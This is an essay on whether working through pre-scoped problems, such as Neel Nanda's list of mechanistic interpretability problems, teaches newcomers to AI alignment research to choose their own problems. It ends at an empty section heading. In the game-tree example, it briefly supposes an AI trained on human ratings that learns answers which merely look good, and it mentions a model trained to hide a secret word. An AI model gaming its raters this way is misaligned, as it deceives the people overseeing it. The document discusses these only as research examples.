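# Whether Solving Pre-Scoped Problems Teaches Alignment Researchers to Choose Problems

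## What pre-scoped problems, problem selection and research taste are

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, and to find out when they do not. Newcomers have two broad skills to learn. Execution skill is the ability to carry a chosen problem through by designing experiments or proofs, running and interpreting them, and writing up the results. Problem selection is the ability to generate candidate problems, judge which are worth the time and drop the rest. Many people begin with a pre-scoped problem, for which someone else has set the question, the bounds and usually the first steps. Hardly anyone doubts that this builds execution skill, but people disagree about how it affects problem selection.

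A computer science graduate who has finished the introductory tutorials and has two free weeks could take a question from a published list, where an experienced researcher has already guessed that a beginner can finish it in that time. Or she could pursue a question that has puzzled her for a while, such as whether a chatbot that gives in when a user insists on a wrong answer still represents the right answer internally. She will probably get a result from the listed question, but with her own she may discover that she cannot say what would count as an answer, or that someone else published it last year. It is far from obvious which project would make her better at choosing her next problem.

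### How much someone else has fixed

Someone who scopes a problem for another person can fix the question, the method, the criterion for success, and the reason an answer would matter. Many problems come with only some of these fixed, so pre-scoping is a matter of degree.

School science has a scale for how much of a problem students are given. According to National Academies Press' *Inquiry in the National Science Education Standards*, Joseph Schwab proposed in the 1960s that teachers could run laboratory classes at three levels of openness. At the most closed level, students receive a question and a method and discover a relationship they did not already know. At the next level, they receive only the question. At the most open level, they start from a phenomenon and have to come up with both the question and the method. Colburn's *Inquiry Primer* (2000) calls roughly the same levels structured,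 guided and open inquiry. Albemarle County Public Schools' *Levels of Inquiry* adds a more closed level, where students confirm a result they already know, such as that antacid tablets react faster in warmer water.

Alignment research has a version of each step. Replicating a published result resembles the antacid experiment. In a more open problem, the newcomer gets a question and a method but nobody knows the answer, and in a still more open one she gets only the question. A mentor's broad agenda is near the open end. For example, a scholar in MATS, a mentorship programme in which newcomers work for some months under an experienced researcher, might hear only that the mentor wants to know what changes inside a language model when a company trains it to chat. The mentor has chosen the general area and the reason for caring about it, and the scholar has to find a specific question.

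Scoping also narrows questions. National Academies Press gives the example of what the global climate will be like in 100 years, a scientific question that is too complex for a school class. Students can instead ask how increasing cloud cover would influence climate change. Narrowing a question takes a good deal of research judgement, which the student who receives the smaller question may never see.

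The comparison with schools is limited because none of these scales measures who decides why an answer would matter. In a school, the people who write the curriculum decide that before the class begins. A researcher has no curriculum, so she has to decide it herself, and she can lose a year if she is wrong.

### A list of ready-made problems

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained neural network's internal numbers to reverse engineer the algorithm it has learned. In December 2022, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda introduced *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts written mainly for people new to the field. Despite the title, a browsable table of the whole series, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, has 339 numbered rows in nine categories. In July 2024, Nanda stopped recommending the series as a source of problems.

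| Category | Entries | Of which rated easiest (A) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | 3 | What does one neuron do in a one-layer language model? |
| Circuits in real language models | 38 | 5 | How does a model continue "Monday, Tuesday" with "Wednesday"? |
| Algorithmic problems | 33 | 9 | How does a small network sort a list of numbers? |
| Superposition (storing more features than the network has dimensions) | 45 | 6 | Do models reserve dimensions for a word's position in the text? |
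| Training dynamics | 38 | 6 | Why does a model learn five-digit addition in sudden jumps, one per digit? |
| Techniques, tooling and automation | 59 | 10 | When does deleting part of a network give a misleading picture of what that part does? |
| Image models | 18 | 0 | Do image generators contain neurons for a painter's style? |
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 22 | 0 | Why does an agent pursue the wrong goal in a slightly different game world? |
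| Learned features in language models | 63 | 25 | Which neurons separate the two meanings of a word like "bat"? |

Nanda rated each problem from A to D, and he calls the ratings rough and subjective. An A problem should take a beginner a few days to two weeks after some preparation. A B problem is approachable but will take at least several weeks. C problems are harder or fuzzier and might take an intern two or three months, and he advises against starting with one. A D problem is exciting and ambitious but "only a rough idea", so the reader has to scope it. The table has 64 rows rated A, 169 rated B, 91 rated C and 15 rated D.

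Entry 2.18, an A problem, is tightly scoped. Earlier researchers had studied how GPT-2 Small, a language model from OpenAI, finishes a sentence in which John and Mary go to a shop and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. They traced the circuit, a set of connected components in the network, that produces the correct answer, "Mary". The entry's question is whether the same circuit arises in a family of language models from Stanford. A newcomer can reuse, almost unchanged, the code that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote for the original study. She therefore starts with a question, a method and a rough idea of what an answer looks like, although she must still decide how similar two circuits have to be before they count as the same. She also has a reason to care about the problem, because Nanda opens each category with an essay on why he thinks the area matters.

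Other entries leave far more open. Problem 2.36 is to find out how few-shot learning works, meaning a model's ability to pick up a task from a handful of examples in its prompt, and it comes with little further scoping. Six entries are labelled "choose your own adventure" and leave the reader to find a problem within a category. Three of the six have an A rating. Easy problems are therefore not always tightly scoped, even on this list, and evidence about "starter problems" in general may mix the two kinds.

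### Which stages of research the list covers

In a later series of posts, which begins with *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), Nanda divides research into four stages. In ideation, the researcher chooses a problem or an area. In exploration, she often does not yet know the right questions to ask, and she aims to gain information by running many quick experiments, plotting the data in different ways and following up what looks odd. Understanding begins once she has a specific hypothesis and some idea of what evidence would count for or against it, and she then tries to convince herself that it is true or false. In distillation, she compresses the findings into a few claims, gathers enough evidence to persuade a sceptic and writes them up.

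Nanda notes that ideation can be a long search across several areas, or a mentor can hand over a problem. Taking a problem from a list is much like getting one from a mentor. The graduate who takes entry 2.18 skips nearly all of ideation and a good part of exploration, because she already knows from the original study which components to look for. She still has to do the understanding and distillation. If she takes the few-shot question, she skips only ideation and will probably spend most of her time on exploration.

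Nanda observes that junior researchers often get stuck early in a project because they expect a clear hypothesis and an obvious next step while they are still exploring. Someone who has seen only problems like 2.18, which come with a hypothesis, could easily form that expectation.

She still has to choose one of the 339 entries, but Nanda gives her a lot of help. He starred the problems that excite him, rated the difficulty of all of them, and told readers that their own excitement about a problem is a good sign. He also filtered the candidates. Because the series was for beginners, he concentrated on concrete problems where he thought it would be easiest to make progress, and he warned that many impactful directions are less concrete. He was therefore selecting for tractability, which is how likely work on a problem is to succeed. The graduate mostly has to rely on his judgment of a problem's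 importance, which is how much a solution would advance the research's goal, here safer AI.

### Generating, evaluating and dropping

Problem selection breaks into three activities, and a set problem exercises them unequally.

Generating means coming up with candidate problems, as the graduate did when she wondered what happens inside a chatbot when it gives in. Education researchers call making new problems or reformulating given ones "problem posing". A tightly scoped entry gives no practice in this at first, though a surprising result may suggest a follow-up question.

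Evaluating candidate problems means judging their importance, tractability and novelty. A beginner who commented on Nanda's guide *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025) asked how to tell, before running any experiments, whether studying a question would break new ground or merely confirm the obvious, once a literature review has confirmed that nobody has studied it. Nanda replied that this is basically a matter of research taste, that it gets much better with time, and that he recommends not caring about it at first.

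Dropping means giving a problem up, and set problems do offer practice at this. In the same guide, Nanda suggests that a newcomer who has learned nothing in two hours should try another approach, and that after two or three dead ends it is fine to pick another problem. The graduate can follow that rule on entry 2.18 as well as on her own question. But this only gives her practice at noticing when she is stuck. Noticing that a problem is not worth the time even though she is making good progress is a different skill, and her experiments will not give her a reason to use it.

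### Research taste

People in the field often say "research taste" when they mean problem selection, but the two overlap without being the same. LessWrong's topic page *Research Taste* defines taste as "the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry", which is close to problem selection. Nanda's *My Research Process* (2025) defines it much more widely, as the intuitions and judgement behind every open-ended decision in a project. These decisions include which problem to choose, whether an anomaly deserves a closer look, which experiment would separate two hypotheses, and which finding to put at the centre of the write-up.

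This difference in usage may explain some of the disagreement about set problems. A newcomer who works through a list of them gets little practice in taste as the forum defines it, but some every day under Nanda's wider definition. His definition is more useful because it lets us distinguish tactical taste (judgement about the next experiment) from strategic taste (judgement about which problem or direction to pursue).

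In practice, these two differ in their feedback loops, the time between making a decision and learning whether it was a good one. Nanda compares intuition to a neural network that starts out badly and improves with training data. An experiment can give results within hours or days, so a newcomer may get feedback dozens of times in a month. A choice of problem may take months or years to prove good or bad, so she will get feedback on very few of these choices.

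Nanda also divides taste into fast intuition, a conceptual grasp of the domain, a picture of which problems in the field matter, and enough conviction to get through setbacks. A pre-scoped problem can clearly build the conceptual grasp and some of the intuition. It is less clear how it would build the picture of what matters, which Nanda thinks people can get more easily from reading and talking to experts. He also warns that people generally have conviction well before their intuitions are good enough to justify it.

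### Three claims that people run together

When someone says that solving given problems does or does not teach people to choose them, they may be making any of three claims.

One possibility is that solving pre-scoped problems directly trains researchers to choose problems. This would be an example of transfer, in which practicing one skill improves another. If this is right, a researcher who has only solved pre-scoped problems should choose noticeably better when she first picks her own than she would have before solving them.

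Another claim is that solving given problems trains the prerequisites of selection, such as knowledge of the domain and a feel for how long experiments take. If so, the first problems she chose herself might still be poor, but she would learn faster from them. Nanda's view lies somewhere between the two claims. He writes in *My Research Process* that improving at one facet of taste often helps with all of them, which sounds like direct training, but he attributes this to better conceptual frameworks and domain knowledge, which are prerequisites.

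The remaining claim is that solving pre-scoped problems takes time away from practising selection. This is true of any other activity, so it is an objection only if the graduate would have learned more about selection by spending that time choosing problems.

A little algebra shows how the claims fit together. Suppose she has $T$ hours, spends the first $s$ of them on set problems and uses the rest to practise choosing. Let $a$ be what an hour on set problems adds to her skill at selection, and $b(s)$ what an hour of choosing adds once she has $s$ hours of set problems behind her. Her total gain is

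$$a s + b(s)(T - s).$$

Direct training means that $a$ is greater than zero. Training the prerequisites means that $b(s)$ rises with $s$. Lost practice means that $b(s)$ is greater than $a$. All of these can hold at once, and in that case the best time to switch is when

$$b'(s)(T - s) = b(s) - a,$$

where $b'(s)$ is the rate at which preparation makes choosing more instructive. The left side is what one more hour of preparation adds to all the hours that remain, and the right side is what she loses by putting off choosing for that hour. If preparation brings diminishing returns, the switch comes later for someone with more time ahead of her, so the same advice need not suit a doctoral student and a person with one free fortnight. Real learning is messier than this, and $a$ and $b$ would be hard to measure.

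People in the debate disagree about which of these claims hold and how strongly. Those who advise starting with set problems rely on direct training, prerequisites or both, and consider the lost practice a minor drawback. Those who want newcomers to choose problems from the start consider it a major one and doubt that direct training has much effect, though they can grant that some prerequisites are necessary. Those who want newcomers to choose problems with a mentor correcting their choices accept that prerequisites are necessary and that delay has drawbacks, and look for ways to help newcomers learn more from each hour of choosing.

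## The case for starting with problems someone else has chosen

Neel Nanda has argued for starting with problems someone else has chosen in more detail than most. He runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and had mentored about 50 people in four years, according to the host who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Nanda thinks choosing problems is important, but that it is the slowest research skill to learn, and that a beginner who worries about it too early will neglect skills that are quicker to learn and would make choosing problems easier.

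### Learning skills in the order of their feedback loops

Nanda sorts research skills by the length of their feedback loops. A learner gets feedback on writing, running and debugging experiments, and on interpreting the results, within minutes or hours. Feedback on learning the field's concepts, exploring without getting stuck and writing up results takes days. It takes weeks to find out whether she ran the right experiments, should have moved to another project, or can recognise a bad idea without doing a whole project on it. It takes months to find out whether she can come up with good ideas. He advises learning the skills in roughly that order.

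This ordering splits problem selection into skills with different feedback loops. Feedback takes weeks for dropping a problem or rejecting a bad candidate, and months only for generating good ideas. A beginner could therefore start practising parts of selection well before she has good ideas of her own.

The table below illustrates how much the length of a loop matters. It assumes a 2,000-hour working year filled with loops of a single length.

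| Loop | Hours each | Loops in a year | Typical error in estimating her success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | 4 | 500 | 2 percentage points |
| Three-day project | 24 | 83 | 5 percentage points |
| Two-week sprint | 80 | 25 | 10 percentage points |
| Six-month project | 1,000 | 2 | 35 percentage points |

In the last column, half of her decisions are assumed to turn out well, and she estimates that rate from her results. With $n$ independent results, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/n}$. This is about 2 percentage points after 500 experiments, which gives her a good idea of how often she is right, but about 35 points after two six-month projects, which tells her almost nothing.

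However, the short loops sit inside the long ones. A two-week sprint fits 20 four-hour experiments, so a year of sprints gives a beginner 25 choices of project and 500 experiments. Letting someone else choose every project would take away those 25 choices without giving her any more experiments. People get more practice at running experiments than at choosing problems, which explains why they learn to run experiments faster, but it doesn't show that a beginner should let someone else choose. To show that, Nanda needs a reason to think that her early choices would teach her little, or that practice on other people's problems would improve her later choices.

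### Cheating on the choice of problem

Nanda tells beginners to "cheat" when they seem to need a skill that is slow to learn before they can start. They can get a problem from a mentor or slightly extend a published paper. For example, one study traced chat models' refusals to a single direction in their internal activity, and a beginner could check whether the same holds in a newer model. This is fairly easy because the beginner can reuse the original data. Applying the method to something other than refusal is harder. Nanda also suggests more open-ended projects, such as taking a model that a researcher has trained to hide a secret word and trying as many methods as possible to find the word. He wants beginners to do some projects of each type.

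The advice belongs to a plan with three stages:

- **Learning the ropes** takes at most a month, or about 200 working hours. The learner writes a small language model from scratch, learns the standard techniques and skims the literature.
- **Mini-projects** take one to five days each, for two to four weeks in total. She treats them as throwaway work and doesn't worry about the quality of the ideas.
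- **Working up to full projects** means sprints of one or two weeks. After each sprint she reviews what happened, and she moves to something else unless the project is going very well.

Learners begin practicing how to come up with ideas during the sprints. Nanda suggests spending at least an hour writing down 20 or more ideas, then rating them. For the best few, learners ask what success would look like, how surprised they would be if a month of work turned up nothing interesting, what skills and resources the project needs, and how it compares with earlier work.

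Nanda's plan includes little set work. At 40 hours a week, learning the ropes and doing the mini-projects take 280 to 360 hours, less than a fifth of a 2,000-hour year. The mini-project stage has room for only three to six three-day projects. A mentor may well keep supplying ideas after that, but the plan gives little support for spending two years working through a list of problems.

He acknowledges that a mentor's suggestions let the learner bypass "the hardest skill (ideation)" and concentrate on execution. He is betting that what she learns in the meantime will help when she has to come up with problems herself.

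### Why a beginner learns little from a failed idea

Nanda tells learners to ask whether a result came from luck, execution or judgement. A beginner often can't tell, which may be the best reason to work on execution first.

Suppose that half of her ideas are workable, that she manages to get a workable idea to work 30% of the time, and that unworkable ideas always fail. When a project fails, the probability that the idea was unworkable is

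$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.7} \approx 0.59.$$

She would have said 50% before she started, so several weeks of work have taught her very little about her choice. If practice raises her 30% to 90%, the same failure gives

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.91.$$

She will also succeed in 45% of her projects instead of 15%, and in this simple model a success proves that the idea was workable. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an hour spent choosing problems might teach her more once she has some execution skill. The previous section's algebra represents this as a rise in $b(s)$.

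Pre-scoped problems also give her clearer feedback on execution. If she repeats a published experiment and gets a different result, she most likely made a mistake, since someone else has already got it to work. The paper could still be at fault, because Nanda warns that many papers are misleading or false. When an untested idea of her own fails, the cause could easily be either the idea or her code. A mentor who reads the code could often tell her which, so this argument is strongest for people who work alone.

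Nanda warns that conviction tends to arrive before good judgement, but his remedy for overconfidence requires beginners to choose some of their own problems quite early. He often mentors people who start out far too attached to flawed ideas and respond badly to criticism. He finds that seeing some of their exciting ideas fail tends to help them, and working on somebody else's idea probably wouldn't have the same effect. He accepts that pursuing an idea they are sure of once or twice and turning out to be wrong is often a good learning experience, especially in a mini-project, where the mistake wastes only a few days.

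### Whether judgement about experiments carries over to problems

Practice on assigned problems can directly teach researchers to choose problems only if judgement carries over from one type of decision to another. Nanda thinks it does, because he regards good judgement as a fairly general skill.

This argument has some merit. When the graduate working on entry 2.18 decides whether to test a larger model or look into an odd component, she has to ask what she would learn, how likely each option is to work, and what else she could do with the afternoon. She would ask similar questions when choosing between two projects.

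But several of Nanda's other observations suggest that the carry-over is limited. He expects people's strategic taste to develop more slowly than their tactical taste, so practice at choosing experiments evidently doesn't improve their choice of problems as quickly. He also finds that taste from other fields often transfers poorly to interpretability, which suggests that research judgement isn't very general. He hopes people with research experience in other fields will learn faster, but they should still expect to relearn some of their instincts.

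His views on industry support the same conclusion. One of the best arguments he has heard for doing a PhD is that it is a good place to learn to set a research agenda, which is harder to learn in companies where agendas often come from above. Researchers in those companies constantly decide which experiment to run next, so the argument suggests that making such decisions isn't enough to teach them to choose a direction.

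These are one mentor's impressions, and none of them measures transfer. They suggest that people mainly carry over knowledge of the field. This also fits Nanda's explanation, which is based on conceptual frameworks and domain knowledge. If knowledge is mainly what transfers, the claim that taste is general adds little to the simpler claim that people need to know a field before they can judge ideas in it.

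Ethan Perez, who supervises alignment projects at Anthropic and outside it, writes in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024) that people who run a lot of experiments get much better at working out what to run next and at picking the right version first time. He leaves choosing projects out of the guide, calling it "important but orthogonal" to its advice. This is weak evidence that skill at running experiments doesn't transfer to choosing projects, since he may only mean that project choice is a separate topic. Still, a supervisor who regularly saw one skill lead to the other might be expected to mention it.

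### What hands-on knowledge adds

The claim about domain knowledge is easier to defend. The graduate's question was whether a chatbot that gives in to a user still represents the right answer internally. Researchers often approach such questions by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads some piece of information from a model's internal activity. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so it might detect the right answer without explaining why the chatbot gave in. Someone who has trained a few probes would probably see quickly that detecting the answer is easy and explaining the chatbot's behavior is hard. A researcher without that experience could spend a month on detection and believe she had finished the project.

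In *AGI safety career advice*, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo tells the many junior researchers who want to do "conceptual research" to assume that such work is useless until it leads to code or theorems. The main exception he allows is threat modelling, which means working out how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. He thinks people may be able to work mainly at a high level once they are senior and have intuitions from hands-on experience, but that juniors who plan to work this way will predictably avoid useful work.

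Ngo recommends the same order in AI governance. He advises newcomers to become experts on one concrete topic first, and lists topics that he wishes had an expert. He would leave broad strategy for later, because it goes much better with detailed expertise. Governance researchers can't test a treaty overnight, so his advice doesn't depend on fast feedback the way Nanda's does. This somewhat supports the idea that detailed knowledge itself matters for judgement.

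Hands-on knowledge mostly helps with judging tractability, though, and helps much less with judging whether a problem is still worth solving. Nanda's 2025 guide lists circuit analysis by intervening on a model's components as a past fad. The techniques remain useful, but once researchers had found the part of a model responsible for a task, they often had no obvious next step. He now thinks identifying a circuit isn't enough for a new contribution. Entry 2.18 is a problem of this kind. The graduate could complete it and get a clean result without seeing any sign in her data that the field had moved on. She would have to learn that from Nanda or from recent papers. He doesn't mind stale topics in mini-projects, where the purpose is to learn, but they show that practice alone doesn't teach her everything she needs to choose problems.

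Nanda acknowledges a similar limit. When a recent graduate asked him how long to spend comparing research agendas before learning the basics of one, he answered that trying some of the basics is one of the best ways to explore. He said a weekend project probably teaches people more about whether they want to do interpretability than a lot of reading does. But he added that trying things is less helpful for someone whose priority is to think deeply about theories of change, or how a line of research would lead to safer AI. It is harder to say whether researchers get usable feedback on importance at all.

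### Other mentors and their reasons

Several other experienced researchers are comfortable with newcomers working on someone else's ideas. Their agreement is some evidence for this approach, but they mostly see people who took that route and had already won a place with a mentor. Nobody knows how Nanda's 50 mentees would have done if they had chosen their own problems from the start. The mentors' reasons also differ, and some have little to do with learning to choose problems.

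Perez's main reason is division of labour. On a newcomer's first project he has often scoped the problem and set the direction, so he puts more weight on how well she executes. Even his general criteria for collaborators lean that way:

| What Perez looks for | Weight |
|---|---|
| Implementing ideas quickly | 45% |
| Getting ideas to work | 25% |
| Day-to-day direction | 10% |
| High-level direction | 10% |
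| Clear communication | 5% |
| Other, such as teamwork | 5% |

He thinks most people can do well on these criteria after 6 to 18 months of trying, although he says he only recently began to meet some of them after five years of research. The weights apply to his own type of highly experimental work with language models and exclude interpretability. The criteria also describe what makes a collaborator useful to a project that already has a director, so someone could score 80% on them and still be poor at deciding what to work on next.

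In an interview, *How I select alignment research projects*, Perez says that for some projects he works out why the direction matters as he goes along. He can often try something and see the result within a day, and sometimes a few messages to a model are enough, so he loses little time if the direction turns out to be unimportant. This somewhat weakens the case for set problems, because beginners can make many bad choices if each one takes only an afternoon.

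Ngo also wants newcomers to look for fast feedback, but mainly to find out what they are good at and enjoy. He thinks the difference between a great fit and a mediocre one matters more than most other differences between jobs in AI safety. He advises people with little research experience to prioritize finding the best possible mentor, even one outside alignment, and recommends replicating papers and then trying to improve on their techniques. Although he postpones choosing problems, he considers the choice important, writing that in alignment theory, asking the right questions is often more important than getting concrete results.

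In *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman (2020) considers the ability to choose the right problems even more important than raw technical skill. He still sees no shame in working on other people's suggestions, because ideas are easy to come by and the skill lies in deciding between them. He wrote the guide for machine learning researchers in general, and originally produced it in 2017 for a fellowship programme at OpenAI.

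Nanda and Schulman disagree about which part of selection is hard. Nanda calls ideation the hardest skill, while Schulman thinks there are plenty of ideas around. If Schulman is right, a list of 339 problems saves the graduate only the easy part, provided she weighs the entries herself instead of taking one Nanda starred. A mentor who gives her a single problem makes the decision Schulman cares about for her.

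Schulman might also have reservations about the kind of starter problem Nanda suggests. *Chase capability*, by an intern at the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, explains that Schulman prefers goal-driven research to idea-driven research. A goal-driven researcher picks something she wants AI to be able to do and solves the problems that prevent it. An idea-driven researcher reads a paper, thinks of an improvement and tests it. Extending a paper is close to idea-driven research, so it could be a good first exercise but a poor model for choosing later projects.

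The alignment researcher Rohin Shah (2021, *FAQ*) distinguishes research leads, who typically have a PhD or similar experience and often set agendas, from research helpers, who generally carry out projects that leads propose. A helper can do valuable work without ever choosing a problem. That is a good reason to learn how to carry out projects, but it gives no reason to expect that helpers will become leads.

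Set problems could also improve selection indirectly. Nanda considers public research the best credential for finding a mentor, and he thinks people learn taste much faster with a mentor. A beginner who finishes a set problem and writes it up may get access to someone who can teach her to choose problems, even if she learned nothing about choosing from the problem itself. This works only if she finds a mentor who does more than hand her the next problem.

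## The case that choosing must be practised from the start

Nanda's advice makes sense if a beginner loses little by putting off choosing problems. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who mentored scholars in the summer 2022 MATS programme, claims in *MATS Models* (2022) that most newcomers waste years by choosing dead-end strategies or subproblems of little value. He also describes the exercises he used to try to remedy this.

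In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), Wentworth guesses that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI, such as one that points out problems in another AI's plans. Newcomers with a more theoretical background tend to reinvent methods by which an AI infers what people want from their behaviour, as Wentworth himself did at first. Based on what he calls very limited data, he thinks most newcomers take about five years to get from their first bad idea to something plausibly useful.

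These newcomers came up with the bad ideas themselves, so their five years aren't evidence against set problems. Both sides can agree that beginners choose badly. Wentworth also claims that people currently mature as a side effect of doing research, and would mature much faster if they practised finding the flaws in their own plans.

Wentworth spent about five years on problems close to alignment before he began working on alignment itself, and he thinks this later saved him three or four years. He also has a "very tentative and subjective" impression that the MATS training he ran saved the median participant about three years. If both guesses are right, a three-month programme did almost as much for people's choice of problems as five years of gaining background knowledge. But the comparison is rough, and Wentworth was judging his own programme by how good the participants' project ideas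 seemed to him.

Other researchers dispute his standard. A commenter, evhub, saw the common first ideas as whole research topics that newcomers mistake for solutions, and didn't consider them bad. In 2026, the organisers of AFFINE, a month-long alignment seminar, wrote in *AFFINE a retrospective* that handing alignment research over to weaker AI systems was a default outcome, although they doubt those systems can handle its philosophical side. The idea Wentworth hears most often from newcomers may still be bad, but the question is open, so a newcomer who learns to drop it has learned to agree with Wentworth and has not necessarily learned to choose well.

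### Looking for the bottlenecks that recur

Wentworth's main exercise for problem selection is the alignment game tree. A group lists strategies for aligning AI, then the ways each would fail, then ways to patch those failures, then the ways the patches would fail, and so on. If a strategy depends on an assumption, the group reviews the evidence for and against it. Once the tree becomes unmanageable, they look for bottlenecks that appear in many branches and consolidate them.

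For example, a group might start with training an AI on human ratings of its answers. This fails if the AI learns to give answers that merely look good, so the group adds a second AI to point out flaws. That fails if the raters can't tell whether the criticisms are honest. Another branch might start with inspecting the AI's internal activity for harmful plans and fail because nobody knows which patterns correspond to harm. After enough branches, the group may notice that several need a way to match the concepts inside an AI to the things people care about, a problem researchers call ontology identification.

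Wentworth says that he, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant started from very different places and ended up working on essentially this problem. He adds that Christiano spent years on approaches that Wentworth considers dead ends, then reached the problem within months of adopting a similar exercise called builder/breaker, in which researchers propose a plan and then try to break it. Wentworth hopes the game tree will help newcomers reach the problem without losing those years.

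The exercise offers much more practice at dropping ideas than ordinary research does. A group can discard a dozen strategies in an afternoon, whereas Nanda expects it to take weeks to learn whether an idea was bad. However, the participants judge strategies only by argument, without building and testing them, so what they learn is only as reliable as their arguments. The convergence on ontology identification is weak evidence that the arguments are good, because three researchers in a small field could easily have influenced one another.

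Radford Neal, another commenter, worried that newcomers would get used to hearing that an idea fails for some reason, and would never discover that the reason is wrong. Wentworth replied that he gives his scholars little feedback on the content of their ideas because he doesn't want them to defer to him. He would rather they did these exercises with peers and learned to look for holes in their ideas themselves.

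Participants in Wentworth's workshops reported that doing each one once was very valuable, but he has no idea how often people should repeat them or whether the workshops have any lasting effect. An exercise on designing fast experiments relied heavily on his own feedback. The training took three weeks, and he thinks he would need more like a year to produce researchers with skills like his own.

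### Attempting problems that have defeated everyone else

With more time, Wentworth would have had scholars practise on what he calls Hard Problems. He has spent at least a month on each of five: solving a notoriously difficult class of logic puzzles efficiently, multiplying matrices faster, factoring large integers quickly, proving the Collatz conjecture about sequences of whole numbers, and beating the financial markets. Scholars have to aim to solve the problem outright, since aiming only to make progress would defeat the purpose. Wentworth expects them to fail, but to discover that the standard tools aren't enough and to pick up habits such as guessing the result before a long calculation and finding out early whether they are on the right track.

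Wentworth therefore does not object to problems merely because other people set them. Someone trying to factor large integers starts with a set question and an unambiguous criterion for success, but she still has to choose her approach. She gets a lot of practice at deciding which subproblem matters, though none at deciding whether factoring is worth her time.

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2004) warns beginners against something very similar in *Principles of Effective Research*. He compares a newcomer who attempts only difficult and important problems to a novice pole vaulter who sets the bar at five metres. She fails every time and learns nothing, because she never finds out what she would have got wrong at a lower height. He has seen people burn out this way. A month on the Collatz conjecture is less risky than a career of such problems, but Nielsen's point about feedback still applies,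 because when practically everyone fails, failure is very little evidence of whether a particular learner chose a sensible approach.

### Learning to recognise an important problem

Nielsen still offers one of the better arguments for practising problem choice early. He distinguishes problem-solvers, who work intensively on well-posed technical problems, from problem-creators, who ask interesting new questions or pose old ones in new ways. Most researchers do some of each. He says physicists are trained mainly to solve problems and get little training in creating them. He thinks the rewards also favour solving, because colleagues can easily see that someone has solved a difficult problem but take longer to see that a technically simple paper asked the right question. In a blog post, *Recognizing important problems*, he agrees with a commenter that most scientists fail to recognise important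 problems when they see them, and that nobody teaches them how.

He describes problem-solvers as looking for a problem that is well posed, probably solvable with the tools they have, and above some minimum level of interest, much as someone might when compiling a starter list. Problem-creators set time aside to survey a field, look for patterns in the questions people ask, and find out why promising ideas failed. A newcomer who is always given problems that meet the solver's criteria has little reason to do any of this.

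Yet Nielsen advises researchers to begin with small, tractable problems and work up to important ones. He wants them to deliberately practise creating problems alongside solving them, which they could do while spending most of their first year on somebody else's questions.

In *You and Your Research*, the transcript of a 1986 talk, the mathematician Richard Hamming (2008) also attributes much of the difference between good and great scientists to their choice of problem. At Bell Labs, he joined the chemists for lunch and asked what the important problems in their field were. About a week later he asked which important problems they were working on, and eventually why they were working on anything else. They stopped welcoming him. Months later, one of them, Dave McCall, said he had thought about the question all summer. McCall went on to head his department and join the National Academy of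 Engineering, and Hamming never heard of the others again. But McCall also said he hadn't changed his research, so the story isn't evidence that he succeeded by picking a better problem.

Hamming calls a problem important only if there is a reasonable way to attack it, so his standard includes what others would call tractability. He doesn't count time travel, teleportation or antigravity as important, though they would have enormous consequences, because nobody has a reasonable way to attack them. Choosing problems by his standard requires knowing what current methods can do, and much of that knowledge comes from using them.

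For years, Hamming spent Friday afternoons discussing only "great thoughts", such as how computers would change science. He estimates that this took 10% of his time. He accepts that people may not control what they work on when they first begin, but a newcomer could do the same while working on set problems and would lose very little execution practice.

He also gives an example of choosing within an assignment. He had to solve equations for the military on an early digital computer, and was using what he calls a rather crummy method when he realised he could use the job to prove that a digital machine could beat the best analogue ones. He developed an elegant method that gave the same results and remained well known for years. By changing the problem slightly, he says, he did important work instead of trivial work. The graduate could likewise ask what entry 2.18 would have to show for anyone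 outside her area of interpretability to care about it. But nobody would make her ask, and she could finish the entry without doing so.

One interpretability course puts such questions first. Bau Lab's *Finding a Good Research Question* recommends that students run some quick checks before they commit to a question. Students confirm that a leading model reliably shows the behaviour they care about, find the smallest open model that does the same, and spend a few hours looking for any sign of structure inside it. The graduate could find out in an afternoon whether a small chatbot gives in often enough for her to study. This partly answers Nanda's worry about slow feedback, because students can discover some bad choices within hours. However, the checks require some technical skill and mostly test tractability.

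### Deferring without noticing

Newcomers who start with other people's questions may also take on the assumptions behind them. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, tsvibt advises people to assume that they already defer to others on many important questions. He says they often go for years without examining something that would greatly affect what they want to think about, and by then they are stuck. He suggests they work out where they are deferring and gradually investigate those questions for themselves.

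The graduate who takes entry 2.18 accepts that tracing circuits in small models is a sensible way to make AI safer. She can do the whole project without examining that belief, because none of her experiments depends on it. If she then picks a similar problem herself, someone else will already have settled the most important part of the choice, which is whether this kind of work makes AI safer.

To avoid this, tsvibt recommends playing builder/breaker with complete proposals for safe AI. He warns that people who work only on components won't learn about "shell games", in which a plan seems sound because its author keeps moving the hard part somewhere else. He suggests breaking five proposals, doing other things for a while, then inventing one or two and breaking those. He thinks people should do 5 or 10 times as much of this as they otherwise would.

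He comes closer to rejecting problem lists than Wentworth, Hamming or Nielsen, who don't reject them. He says newcomers can't read up on what the problems of alignment are because the field has failed to state them well or choose between them: "There's no list." This implies that nobody could yet write a good list of the core problems, but not that solving listed problems leaves beginners worse off. His advice is only for people who want to solve the core of alignment, and he tells anyone mainly looking for a job to go elsewhere. He gives no evidence for it and doesn't know whether his own mentoring has succeeded.

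He has suggested to perhaps ten people that they take some other job and spend five hours a week thinking about alignment from scratch. It may have worked for a few, including himself, who ended up at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research organisation. He guesses that most people who try it adopt their employer's opinions. If he is right, five hours a week may not be enough to offset the time spent working on problems someone else chose.

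### Learning from good problems only

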